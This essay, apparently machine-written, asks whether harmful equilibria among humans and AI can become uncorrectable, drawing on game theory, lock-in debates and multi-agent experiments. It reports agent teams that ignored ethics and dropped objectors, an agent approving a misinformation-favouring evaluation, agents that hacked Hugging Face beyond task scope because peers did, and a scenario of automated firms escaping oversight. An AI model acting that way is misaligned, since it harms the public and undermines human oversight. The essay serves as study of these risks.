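# Can a harmful equilibrium in a system of humans and AI become permanently uncorrectable?

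## What would it mean for a harmful equilibrium to be uncorrectable?

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. Examples include a hospital that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to draft its records and a stock market in which programs place many of the orders. We call an AI system inside a sociotechnical system an aligned component if it does what its user or developer intends when someone tests it alone.

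A system made of good parts can still produce bad results. For example, drivers who each drive sensibly still produce traffic jams. Most jams clear, but some harmful arrangements persist because each participant does best by carrying on as before. These arrangements can last long after everyone involved has noticed the harm. Could such an arrangement among people and AI systems withstand every later attempt to correct it? Answering this question requires a handful of concepts, several of them from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

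### The checking game

Suppose several organisations use AI to write technical reports, and each relies on the others' reports. The AI is an aligned component. It writes the report its user wants, with an occasional error that a careful human reader would catch. Each organisation either pays staff to check the output or skips the check. The payoffs below are invented and are measured in whatever unit the organisations care about.

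| | All check | All skip | Lone checker among skippers | Lone skipper among checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Second version | 7 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

If all the organisations check, they work from reliable reports, whereas if they all skip checking, they save on staff but work from one another's errors. An organisation that checks alone pays for the staff and still has to use bad reports. The two versions differ only in what happens to an organisation that skips alone. In the first, the others catch its errors and stop trusting it. In the second, they don't notice, so it saves on staff and still gets their reliable reports.

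In the first version, an organisation that stops checking while all the others check falls from 7 to 4, so none stops. If everyone skips, an organisation that starts checking falls from 5 to 2, so none starts. Both states are equilibria, meaning that no single participant gains by changing behaviour alone. The all-skip state is also a harmful equilibrium, meaning one that is worse for the people affected than another state they could jointly have reached. In that state, the AI does its job and the managers respond sensibly to their incentives, so an inspector who visited any one organisation would find nobody acting foolishly.

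This is a coordination trap, a harmful equilibrium that a joint switch would end for good, because the better state is also an equilibrium. Not every organisation has to join the switch. Suppose a share *p* of the other organisations check, and payoffs change linearly with *p*. Checking then brings 2 + 5*p* and skipping brings 5 − *p*. Checking is the better choice once *p* passes one half, so after a clear majority has switched, the rest follow out of self-interest.

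In the second version, skipping yields 5 + 4*p*, which is 3 − *p* more than checking yields, so skipping is better whatever the others do. If the organisations sign an agreement and all begin checking at once, each gets 7 but could get 9 by skipping. One stops checking, then another, and each departure lowers the payoff of those who remain, until all are back at 5. This is a social dilemma, a harmful equilibrium that returns after a joint switch because each participant gains by defecting from the better state. With two players it is the prisoner's dilemma.

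The economist Amartya Sen drew the same distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), while asking how much a society ought to save. He called the social dilemma the "isolation paradox" and the coordination trap the "assurance problem". *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates the assurance problem as one in which cooperation is a player's best reply only if *all* the others cooperate. This condition is stricter than in the checking game, where half is enough, so doubt about a single participant can keep everyone in the worse state.

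The two games need different remedies. In a coordination trap, the organisations already want to switch and lack only confidence that the others will, so an agreed date or a common standard may be enough. Alternatively, a sponsor can guarantee a payment of slightly more than 3 to any organisation that checks while half or more of the others skip. Checking is then the better choice whatever the others do, so everyone checks, the sponsor pays nothing, and it can later withdraw the guarantee.

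The same promise fails in the social dilemma because it removes the risk of checking alone but not the 2 points that an organisation gains by skipping when the others check. Somebody has to change the payoffs and keep them changed. A fine of 5 on any organisation caught skipping by partners that check would reduce the 9 to 4, which would restore the first version of the game. Hammond describes this conversion, from isolation paradox to assurance problem, as what a utilitarian should want. The organisations would still have to switch together, and the dilemma would return if the authority that levies the fine closed or stopped enforcing it. A lasting cure for a social dilemma therefore depends on a lasting corrective mechanism, meaning anything that detects a harm and changes the system in response, such as a regulator, a court or an audit.

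Rewarding everybody when the overall compliance rate rises may fail in a large group, because one participant among thousands barely changes that rate. Hammond points out that each participant may then still do better by defecting, unless the payoff from cooperating jumps sharply at the point where everyone cooperates. It is safer to base the reward or fine on each participant's own conduct.

It can be hard for players to tell which version of the game they are in. The two versions differ only in the payoff to someone who skips while the others check, and nobody receives that payoff while everyone skips. An observer of the all-skip state would see payoffs of 5 in both versions. To tell them apart, the observer might have to get everyone to switch to checking together and see whether the switch holds.

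### Long-lasting states and permanent ones

A state is an equilibrium if nobody gains by moving alone, but it can still end by accident. It is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, on ground that shakes at random. After a small shake, the ball rolls back down. If the valley walls have a finite height and the shaking has no upper limit, some shake will eventually throw the ball over the top. A deeper valley only makes the wait longer. A state like this is called metastable because it lasts very long but a large enough chance disturbance will end it. An absorbing state is one that a system has zero probability of leaving once it enters. The ball would be in an absorbing state if the valley were too deep for any possible shake to throw it out, or if the ground had stopped shaking altogether.

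Both kinds of state can arise in the checking game. Suppose ten organisations are in the coordination trap, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance per year of trying a check for some stray reason, such as a new manager. At least six must try it in the same year for checking to catch on, which happens about once in 6,800 years on average. The state is metastable, though nobody living in it would notice how it differed from a permanent one. Now suppose instead that the organisations have dismissed everyone who knew how to check and cannot train anyone new. The stray trials stop, and the state is absorbing, even though the payoffs are the same. Permanence therefore depends on facts that are not in the payoff table, above all the exit hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a system leaves its present state.

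### What authors mean by lock-in

Writers on the long-term future discuss these matters as "lock-in", which they define in different ways. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) comes close to the idea of an absorbing state when he describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The bad set could be a world without humans, one without civilisation, or a dystopia from which civilisation cannot recover. Elsewhere he writes of aspects of the future that have become "almost impossible to change".

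*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It defines lock-in as a fall in uncertainty rather than as the impossibility of change. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. In the checking game, lock-in would come at about the moment when most organisations had settled on skipping, because either habit might have won until then and skipping would almost certainly win afterwards.

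Under this definition, a feature can be locked in even if it later changes or does not exist yet. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and gives the example of a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might change a great deal in later centuries, but the result of the contest could still have settled much about how the future goes.

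MacAskill thinks this is the best available definition of lock-in, but its vagueness leads him to use the term less. It doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, in which an outcome depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. He also found, while drafting the essay, that the term caused a lot of confusion. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which he applies to effects that could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good one should expect the future to be.

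Formation Research, a group that focuses on lock-in, uses a looser definition. It counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, within error bounds chosen case by case, so the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza both qualify. This definition is attractive because researchers can measure stability, in the world or in a simulation. But it is so broad that the group then has to narrow its attention to lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. MacAskill's worry about permissive definitions applies here. A pleasant society that lasted for thousands of years would count as locked in if described coarsely enough, though few people would intuitively call it that.

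### "Cannot" and "will not"

MacAskill has a more serious objection to any definition that requires leaving to be impossible. It misses cases in which people with power keep shaping a society in the same way, even though they could change their minds and alter it. For example, a dictator who renews an oppressive law every year could let it lapse. Forethought treats these as among the central cases that the idea of lock-in ought to cover, and this seems right.

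In the checking game, by contrast, every director might want to leave the all-skip state, but none of them can end it alone. Ord's types of dystopia help to sort such cases by who wants them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want it, mistakenly. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates the undesired kind with a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it. This is an extreme coordination trap, because if everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would gain by starting again.

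"Cannot" and "will not" also call for different evidence. To show that nobody can change a state, one has to go through the routes out of it and find each one closed. To show that the powerful will not change it, one has to predict what they will want, and what their successors will want after them. Historically that second prediction has been unsafe over long periods, because rulers die and cannot choose exactly what the next generation will value. (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit.)

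A state is uncorrectable if no one who wants a way out has a feasible series of steps that leads out. An enforced dystopia can meet this condition even if its ruler could quickly end it, because the ruler doesn't want to leave. The condition is harder to apply to a desired dystopia. If nobody wants a way out, it holds trivially, as it would for a happy village. The sensible test in that case is whether a person who came to want something else could argue for it, persuade others and win a change. If so, the state lasts by consent and can still be corrected.

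### Four questions about any claimed lock-in

When someone claims that an arrangement has become locked in, we can ask whom it harms, who can't correct it, what people would have to give up to correct it, and how long it will stay uncorrectable.

Whether an equilibrium is harmful depends on whose interests we count and what we compare it with. The payoff table for the checking game includes only the organisations, not the people who act on faulty reports. With different payoffs, universal skipping could be best for every organisation but bad for the public, and the organisations would then not want to leave it. The comparison also depends on one's ethics. The EA Forum entry notes that a classical utilitarian might consider a world a dystopia if it were permanent, even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people in rich countries do today, because so much more happiness had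 been attainable. Full compliance is not always the best alternative. Hammond gives the example of voting, where it is rarely worthwhile for every single person to turn out.

Whether an equilibrium can be corrected depends on who is trying to correct it. If all ten organisations are skipping, no single organisation can end the practice, but six acting together can. A regulator with the power to fine could end it without waiting for the six. So a claim that an equilibrium is "uncorrectable" is incomplete unless it specifies which people, with which powers, cannot correct it, and whether they could act together.

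Calling an exit "feasible" leaves out how much people would lose by attempting it. The first organisation to check gives up 3 points for as long as it is alone, while the first citizen to refuse the electric shocks dies. Ord's "almost impossible" could cover both an exit that would take a war and one that would only take more money than anybody has yet offered. These call for different responses because what an exit requires can change. For example, a method of checking that gives up fewer points might make it possible to escape an equilibrium that had looked inescapable for decades.

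Claims about how long a harmful equilibrium could last range from decades to longer than our species has existed. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on transformative AI, discusses societies that stay stable for billions of years and lists this idea among the weakest points of its series. Nobody could confirm such a claim by observation. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines an observer just after a totalitarian takeover of the world that seems highly likely to be permanent. The observer would naturally call it an existential catastrophe. But there is some chance, however small, that the dictatorship will be short-lived, and under a definition based on what actually happens, the observer would then be wrong. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, which an observer can apply at the time. People living in a harmful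 equilibrium can likewise only estimate the probability that it is permanent, and any such estimate should include a number or at least a range.

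## Can well-behaved AI systems settle into a harmful pattern together?

The organisations in the checking game got stuck because of their payoffs, which were fictional. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems get stuck in a similar way. Researchers have begun to put language models into groups and compare what the group does with what one model does alone. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to text. People usually call a model an agent when it acts repeatedly or plays a role in such a group.

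### Fifty copies of one model

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave 50 copies of one model a choice between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the simulation picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. Its answer replaced its earlier one. The agents exchanged no arguments, had no memory of earlier turns and received no reward for agreeing.

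The researchers tracked the collective opinion *m*, which is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total number of agents. An even split gives *m* = 0, and full agreement gives +1 or −1.

The opinion that a group of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B settled on depended on how many held it at the start. When the 50 agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to the first. When 35 started with the second, some runs ended close to unanimity on the first and others close to unanimity on the second. When 45 started with the second, the group stayed there in virtually every run.

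This did not always happen. From every starting point, the Gemma agents moved to renewables on energy, and agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, moved to self-identification on the gender pair. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a population that holds the opposite of the opinion it reaches when it starts evenly split.

### How conformity can outweigh a model's own bias

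To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent picked the first opinion for each possible split among the others. One formula fitted almost all the results:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh β(*m* + *h*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and answers at random, while at high β even a slim majority influences it strongly. *h* is the model's own bias, positive if it favours the first opinion. Bias and collective opinion are in the same units, so a bias of 0.1 has the same effect on an agent as 5 in every 100 agents switching from the second opinion to the first.

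For β = 2, the table gives the chance that the next agent picks the opinion its model is biased towards, with a weak bias and a stronger one.

| Share now holding the favoured opinion | 2% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the next agent picks it, *h* = 0.1 | 3% | 6% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Chance the next agent picks it, *h* = 0.4 | 10% | 17% | 50% | 69% | 83% | 96% |

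The share tends to fall when the chance is lower than the present share, and to rise when it is higher. With the weak bias, support for the favoured opinion falls from 30% to about 3.5%, where the few agents who drift back to it balance the few who drift away. The tipping point is about 40%, above which the population climbs to near unanimity on the favoured opinion. With the stronger bias, the chance exceeds the share in every column, so the population recovers even from 2%.

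In the weak-bias population, each member picks the favoured opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly divided. Yet about 48 of the 50 members can keep supporting the other opinion.

Somewhere between a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.4, the trap disappears. A population reproduces its present state when *m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*). For a weak bias this equation has three solutions: near-unanimity on the favoured opinion, near-unanimity on the other, and the tipping point between them. As the bias grows, the tipping point moves towards the trapped state, and at a critical bias the two merge and vanish. At the merger, the curve on the right of the equation just touches the straight line on the left, so both have a slope of 1. That condition gives |*m*| = √(1 − 1/β), and putting this back into the equation gives the critical bias:

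*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 the first term is 0.707 and the second is 0.441, so the critical bias is about 0.27. A population with this degree of conformity can stay opposed to its bias only if the bias is smaller than that. In terms of behaviour, this means a model that picks its favoured opinion less than about 74% of the time when the others are evenly split.

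More conformity makes the trap much larger. At β = 4 the critical bias is about 0.54, so a model that picks its favourite 98% of the time when the group is evenly split can still get trapped. At β = 1 or below, there is no trap at any bias. Physicists have long used the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others while an outside field pulls it one way. A magnet can stay pointed against a weak field in the same way that the 48 agents stay trapped.

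### How common the trap was

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and six trivial, such as pizza versus pasta. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a population can stay opposed to its bias. The share was about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT.

They then checked the boundary against group behaviour. For each model they drew 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations per pair, starting with about 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Populations inside the predicted region tended to stay on that side, and those outside it tended to switch back. Because the two numbers come from how single agents respond to a list, a developer can estimate whether a group will get trapped before running one.

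The S-shape also appeared under five wordings of the prompt (tested on three models), three settings of randomness (two models), and group sizes from 20 to 500 (three models). Rewording the prompt changed the fitted numbers somewhat, enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In bigger groups, conformity stayed level or rose and the model's own bias tended to shrink, so a group of 500 is probably no safer than a group of 50.

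These populations also showed hysteresis, which means that removing a pressure does not always restore the earlier state. The researchers gradually increased outside pressure towards one opinion and then reversed it. The population switched opinions at different levels of pressure in each direction, so at the same level it could hold either opinion, depending on its history. Slow adjustment may explain some of this gap, because the researchers allowed only 50 update steps at each level. But when they removed the pressure altogether, a population inside the region kept its new opinion, while one outside it went back. The agents had no memory of the pressure, so its effect could last only through the list of current opinions, which each agent read and then helped to renew.

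### What a trapped opinion amounts to

"Misaligned" in this study means only "against the model's own default", whether or not that default is good. A population of agents stuck on pasta when its model's default is pizza counts as misaligned, and so would a population talked out of a bad default. The agents also had no payoffs and no one acted on their answers, so the trapped state was stable but not a harmful equilibrium in the sense used for the checking game.

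Conventions come closer to that game, because people follow a convention, such as driving on the left, when they benefit from doing what others do. De Marzo and colleagues cite Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), published in *Science Advances*, as evidence that language models build conventions through local interactions. They also cite Flint and colleagues (2025) for the finding that interaction can amplify, suppress or invert individual models' biases. If models can form conventions, they can presumably form poor ones, and a poor convention would persist for the same reason as a good one.

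The set-up also encouraged conformity. Each agent had to choose one of two labels and saw only what the others had chosen. It had no facts about energy or gender, no task to complete and no option to abstain. The models did little or no explicit reasoning before they answered, and they were small or, by late 2026, old. The "Gemini" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its reasoning switched off, and the "ChatGPT" was GPT-5 mini with its reasoning at the minimum setting. A model that reasoned about the merits might conform less.

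De Marzo and colleagues instead expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable, but their comparison gives this limited support. In three families of models, the larger version tended to follow the majority more, but the effect was strong in only one, Qwen2.5. In the other two, the larger version also had slightly stronger biases of its own, which works against the trap.

Some evidence of the same reasoning comes from outside the laboratory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The remark suggests that agents with a real task can treat the behaviour of others as a reason to act the same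 way, though it doesn't establish that this agent would have stopped if its peers had.

The abstract says that a small number of agents can shift a population "irreversibly", but the simulations were finite, and the fitted formula implies that the trapped state is metastable rather than permanent. In the worked example, each agent in that state still has a 3.5% chance of picking the favoured opinion at its turn, so eventually enough agents will pick it together for the population to escape. The wait grows steeply with population size, as a later section explains.

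The prompt complicates this because, as printed, it never names the two options. The agent learns of them only from the list of what the others support. If all 49 others support fossil fuels, the word "renewable" appears nowhere, and the agent has hardly any way to choose it. Unanimity would then be close to an absorbing state (one the system cannot leave), however strong the model's bias. The effect is an accident of the wording, but it resembles what happened in the organisations that dismissed everyone who knew how to check, in that an alternative may stop being available once nobody holds it.

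Even so, anyone who can edit what the agents see could easily correct such a population from outside. The agents are trapped because they see only one another. The operator could delete the list and start again from an even split, and the agents would then go to their default.

### Teams that do better business and worse ethics

The opinion experiment provides little evidence about harm, so it helps to look at agents that produce something. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the main experiments.

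Ten of the twelve jobs were consultancy briefs, each based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One brief was to advise a regional bank on how to expand and raise its margins. Regulators said Countrywide Financial had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending. The agents on a team had different roles, such as research director or cost analyst. They emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate the team's discussion itself.

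The other two jobs were programming tasks with a built-in conflict. In one, the agents built a system to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which misinformation tended to attract more. In the other, they built a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest policy missed some sepsis cases.

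The researchers ran each consultancy brief 15 times and each programming task 50 times. Another language model graded the proposals, using a case-competition rubric for business value and a rubric adapted from Claude's published constitution for ethics. The programming tasks needed no judge because their outcomes (views, costs, misinformation and missed cases) can be counted directly. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, for Claude Opus 4.1 and for its successor.

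| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better at business but scored worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings, and in consultancy the ethics gap was almost half the scale. Only about 22% of the gap arose because single agents refused more of the briefs and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by the likely consequences of carrying them out. The crowdworkers gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, a gap in the same direction as the automated grader's but somewhat smaller.

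The transcripts suggest that the gap arose from how the teams divided the work. A manager agent split the job into parts and wrote an instruction for each. The instructions left out ethics, and agents tended to ignore whatever their instructions left out. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those asked for financial projections or a web search just supplied them. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics. On the news task, single agents mostly added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, and the teams almost never did.

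The agents that objected had little effect. The other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that assembled the proposal heard mainly from those that had gone along. In one run of the news task, an agent devised an evaluation that favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

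In human organisations, objectors and reviewers help correct problems, but here both failed without anyone attacking them. An agent focused on cost projections did not need emails about fairness, so it left their senders out. The study does not show that such a pattern lasts, because each team did one job and then ceased to exist, and nobody tried to reform it halfway through.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in consultancy and sepsis treatment. On the news task, single agents and teams using Opus 4.5 became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not narrow. The researchers found no general gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and agents that couldn't format their emails correctly held back teams of GPT-5 mini. The gap did not depend strongly on team structure across 90 sampled organisations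 of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and lines of communication.

So a developer can't use one agent's good result to predict how a team of agents will behave. Opus 4.5 improved on the news task when tested alone, but the team's disadvantage did not shrink.

### Does alignment compose?

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a system is not necessarily aligned just because all its parts are. A table with only wooden parts is always a wooden table, but a machine with only cheap parts can be expensive if it has enough of them.

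The mathematician Andrew Critch made this argument before these experiments, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He observed that most work on alignment concerns one person and one AI system. He considered it inadequate for preventing disasters on the scale of human extinction, because advanced AI will operate among many people and many systems. Part of his case is arithmetic. Suppose society carries out an AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. If failures are independent, we must be about 99.99994% sure of each operation to be just 55% sure that none fails. A system can pass any realistic test of its alignment and still fall far short of that level of reliability.

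The other part concerns processes that continue regardless of who takes part in them. Critch's sequel, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Different people can walk at the front without changing the destination. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group than by persuading only that person.

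Critch tells a story in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors that already have. The automated companies trade with one another ever faster, until regulators and even their own boards can no longer follow what they do. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, society depends on the companies too much to stop them. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and both versions end the same way. Competitive pressure drives every version, so fixing or shutting down one company would only leave room for another.

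The story's weak point is that something has to prevent the companies from negotiating a way out. If every company's AI really served its owners, and the owners could see disaster coming, the AI systems should warn them and help them negotiate. Critch's competitive pressure could prevent this if each board tells its AI to stop checking in, because check-ins take time and rivals have dropped them. That is a social dilemma, like the second version of the checking game. Each AI then obeys its instructions perfectly, and the failure is that the boards never reached an agreement. Whether AI would make such agreements easier or harder to reach is an open question, and the story works only if AI would not help enough.

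Großmann makes the most general version of the claim. He argues that developers have to establish alignment separately for the model, the group of models, and the society in which the group operates, because success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. He draws on the two experiments above and on two others from 2026. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting aims, although talk of collusion did not always lead to collusion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision, even with identical models and prompts.

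Großmann's example of a system that includes people is predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. A program sends more officers to a district with more recorded crime. Those officers record more crime there, and the program is updated with the new figures and sends even more officers. This can happen even if the figures are accurate wherever the police go. The program and the officers both work as intended, but together they produce the evidence that keeps the pattern in place. This example is more relevant to harmful equilibria than a group of chatbots choosing between opinions, because the people who might correct the pattern would rely on those same figures.

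Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and engagement-maximising recommendation systems that have increased polarisation. They add that AI changes the payoffs of everyone around it and so can tip a society from one equilibrium into a worse one, from which escape "may be costly or impossible". They cite network effects, dependence on infrastructure, and habit, including the habit of relying on AI, which a later section covers. These are reasons to expect escape to be hard, but they do not establish that it would be impossible.

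One clear counterexample would be enough to show that good components don't guarantee a good whole. The Opus 4.1 teams come close to being one, but their individual agents were imperfect to begin with. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The results for Opus 4.5 in consultancy and sepsis treatment don't fit the stronger claim that groups of aligned agents generally go wrong.

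One could also reject the claim by defining an aligned system as one that would notice it was contributing to a collective harm and do something about it. Any harmful group would then contain a misaligned member. Großmann answers that if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the word explains nothing and nobody can test for it in advance. It is also unclear whose wishes the system should follow. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents arranging aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics firm. The charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens helped first, and the firm wants to keep costs down. An agent that acted as a better citizen by putting the common good ahead of its client's wishes would be less aligned by the usual standard.

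### Can rules of interaction restore it?

The best reply to all this accepts that aligned systems don't automatically form an aligned group, but holds that people can design rules of interaction that make the group aligned. Human institutions already work this way. For example, companies rely on audits and separate duties, not only on the honesty of individual accountants. Shen and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they say a team of aligned agents is aligned only if its designers build it to preserve the constraints that apply to the whole job. Critch, too, treats preventing harmful collective processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which self-interested choices lead to a good result. Trivedi and colleagues want AI researchers to treat institutions as a basic part of what they design.

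There is little evidence for the reply so far. The gap narrowed with Opus 4.5 because of a better model, not better rules. Shen and colleagues tried simple versions of the most obvious rule, having agents review one another's work, but these did not close the gap. Their account of the cause suggests trying something more specific, such as writing the ethical limits of the whole job into every sub-task, or preventing agents from dropping an objector from their emails. Großmann mentions a proposal by Truong and colleagues (2026) to test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair mechanisms can stop agents from overusing shared computing resources and help them recover afterwards. The proposal has no results yet.

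The fitted formula suggests a remedy for the opinion trap. In the population with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, stuck with 3.5% of agents on its favoured opinion, the operator could run one round in which every agent answers without seeing the others. If an agent with no information behaves as it would facing an even split, each picks the favoured opinion with a probability of 60%. In a group of 50, the share who pick it will almost certainly be above the tipping point of 40%. Once the agents can see one another again, conformity moves the group to a stable majority for the favoured opinion, without another blind round.

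The rule can be temporary because the opinion trap works like a coordination trap. Critch's companies, by contrast, are in a social dilemma, so a rule restoring human check-ins would have to last as long as the competition did.

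## How do inferior arrangements persist, and what has ended them?

The groups of AI agents in those experiments ran too briefly for anyone to observe one staying trapped for a generation. Human societies provide a longer record. People have kept methods and customs for decades or centuries after many of them came to think an alternative was better, and some of those customs then disappeared within a few years. Economists have mostly studied this persistence in markets for technology.

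### How a small lead becomes unbeatable

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive in random order, each when their old machine wears out. They choose A or B and keep it from then on. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. But everyone also gets more from a technology that already has many users, because experience with it leads to better designs. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

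| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 2 for each user of A | 5 + 2 for each user of B |
| S-type | 5 + 2 for each user of A | 10 + 2 for each user of B |

If the first arrival is an R-type, she compares 10 with 5 and takes A. If an S-type comes next, he compares 7 with 10 and takes B. At this stage people follow their own tastes, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails.

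Suppose A is two users ahead. An S-type who chose A would gain 4 points from its larger following but lose 5 by giving up B, which he prefers, so he still takes B. If A is three users ahead, he would gain 6 and lose 5, so he takes A. R-types prefer A anyway, so everyone now chooses it, which extends its lead. In general, S-types switch when A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the value of one extra user, which here is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5.

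With these numbers, one technology takes over after nine arrivals on average. If A's lead is *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 3)/6. This chance is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 if the first arrival is an R-type, and 5/6 if the second is too. Someone who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would win but not which one, because that depends on whose machines wore out first. Arthur calls such causes "historical small events".

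The winner can also be the worse technology. In an example from the 1989 article, all adopters are alike, and the first gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B. B's payoff grows faster with adoption, so B is better if more than 30 people adopt it. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to each later person, and nobody adopts B.

A small subsidy can't undo the result once A has a large lead. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would bring the S-types back to B when A is three users ahead, but it would take more than 35 points when A is 20 ahead. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner instead, so a government that wants to keep both alive has to get the amount almost exactly right.

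The locked-in state in this model is absorbing partly because Arthur assumes that users choose once and never leave, and that no third technology arrives. Stray choices alone would not change much. Suppose that after A takes over, one arrival in ten picks B for no good reason. A's lead still grows by an average of eight users for every ten arrivals. Once the lead reaches 10, the chance that it ever falls low enough for S-types to return to B is about one in 43 million. In the checking game, stray trials would eventually have freed the ten organisations, because their number was fixed. Here every past choice counts for ever, so the lead keeps growing and a reversal becomes less and less likely. If machines wore out and their owners had to choose again, the lead would eventually stop growing and chance could overturn it, though perhaps only after a very long wait. Arthur also notes that if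 the benefit of extra users levels off, the two technologies can share the market.

### The keyboard dispute

The economic historian Paul David gave this theory its best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, who invented an early typewriter, rearranged its keys by trial and error because the metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics more or less completed the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without these bars, which didn't need the layout. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without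 the bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

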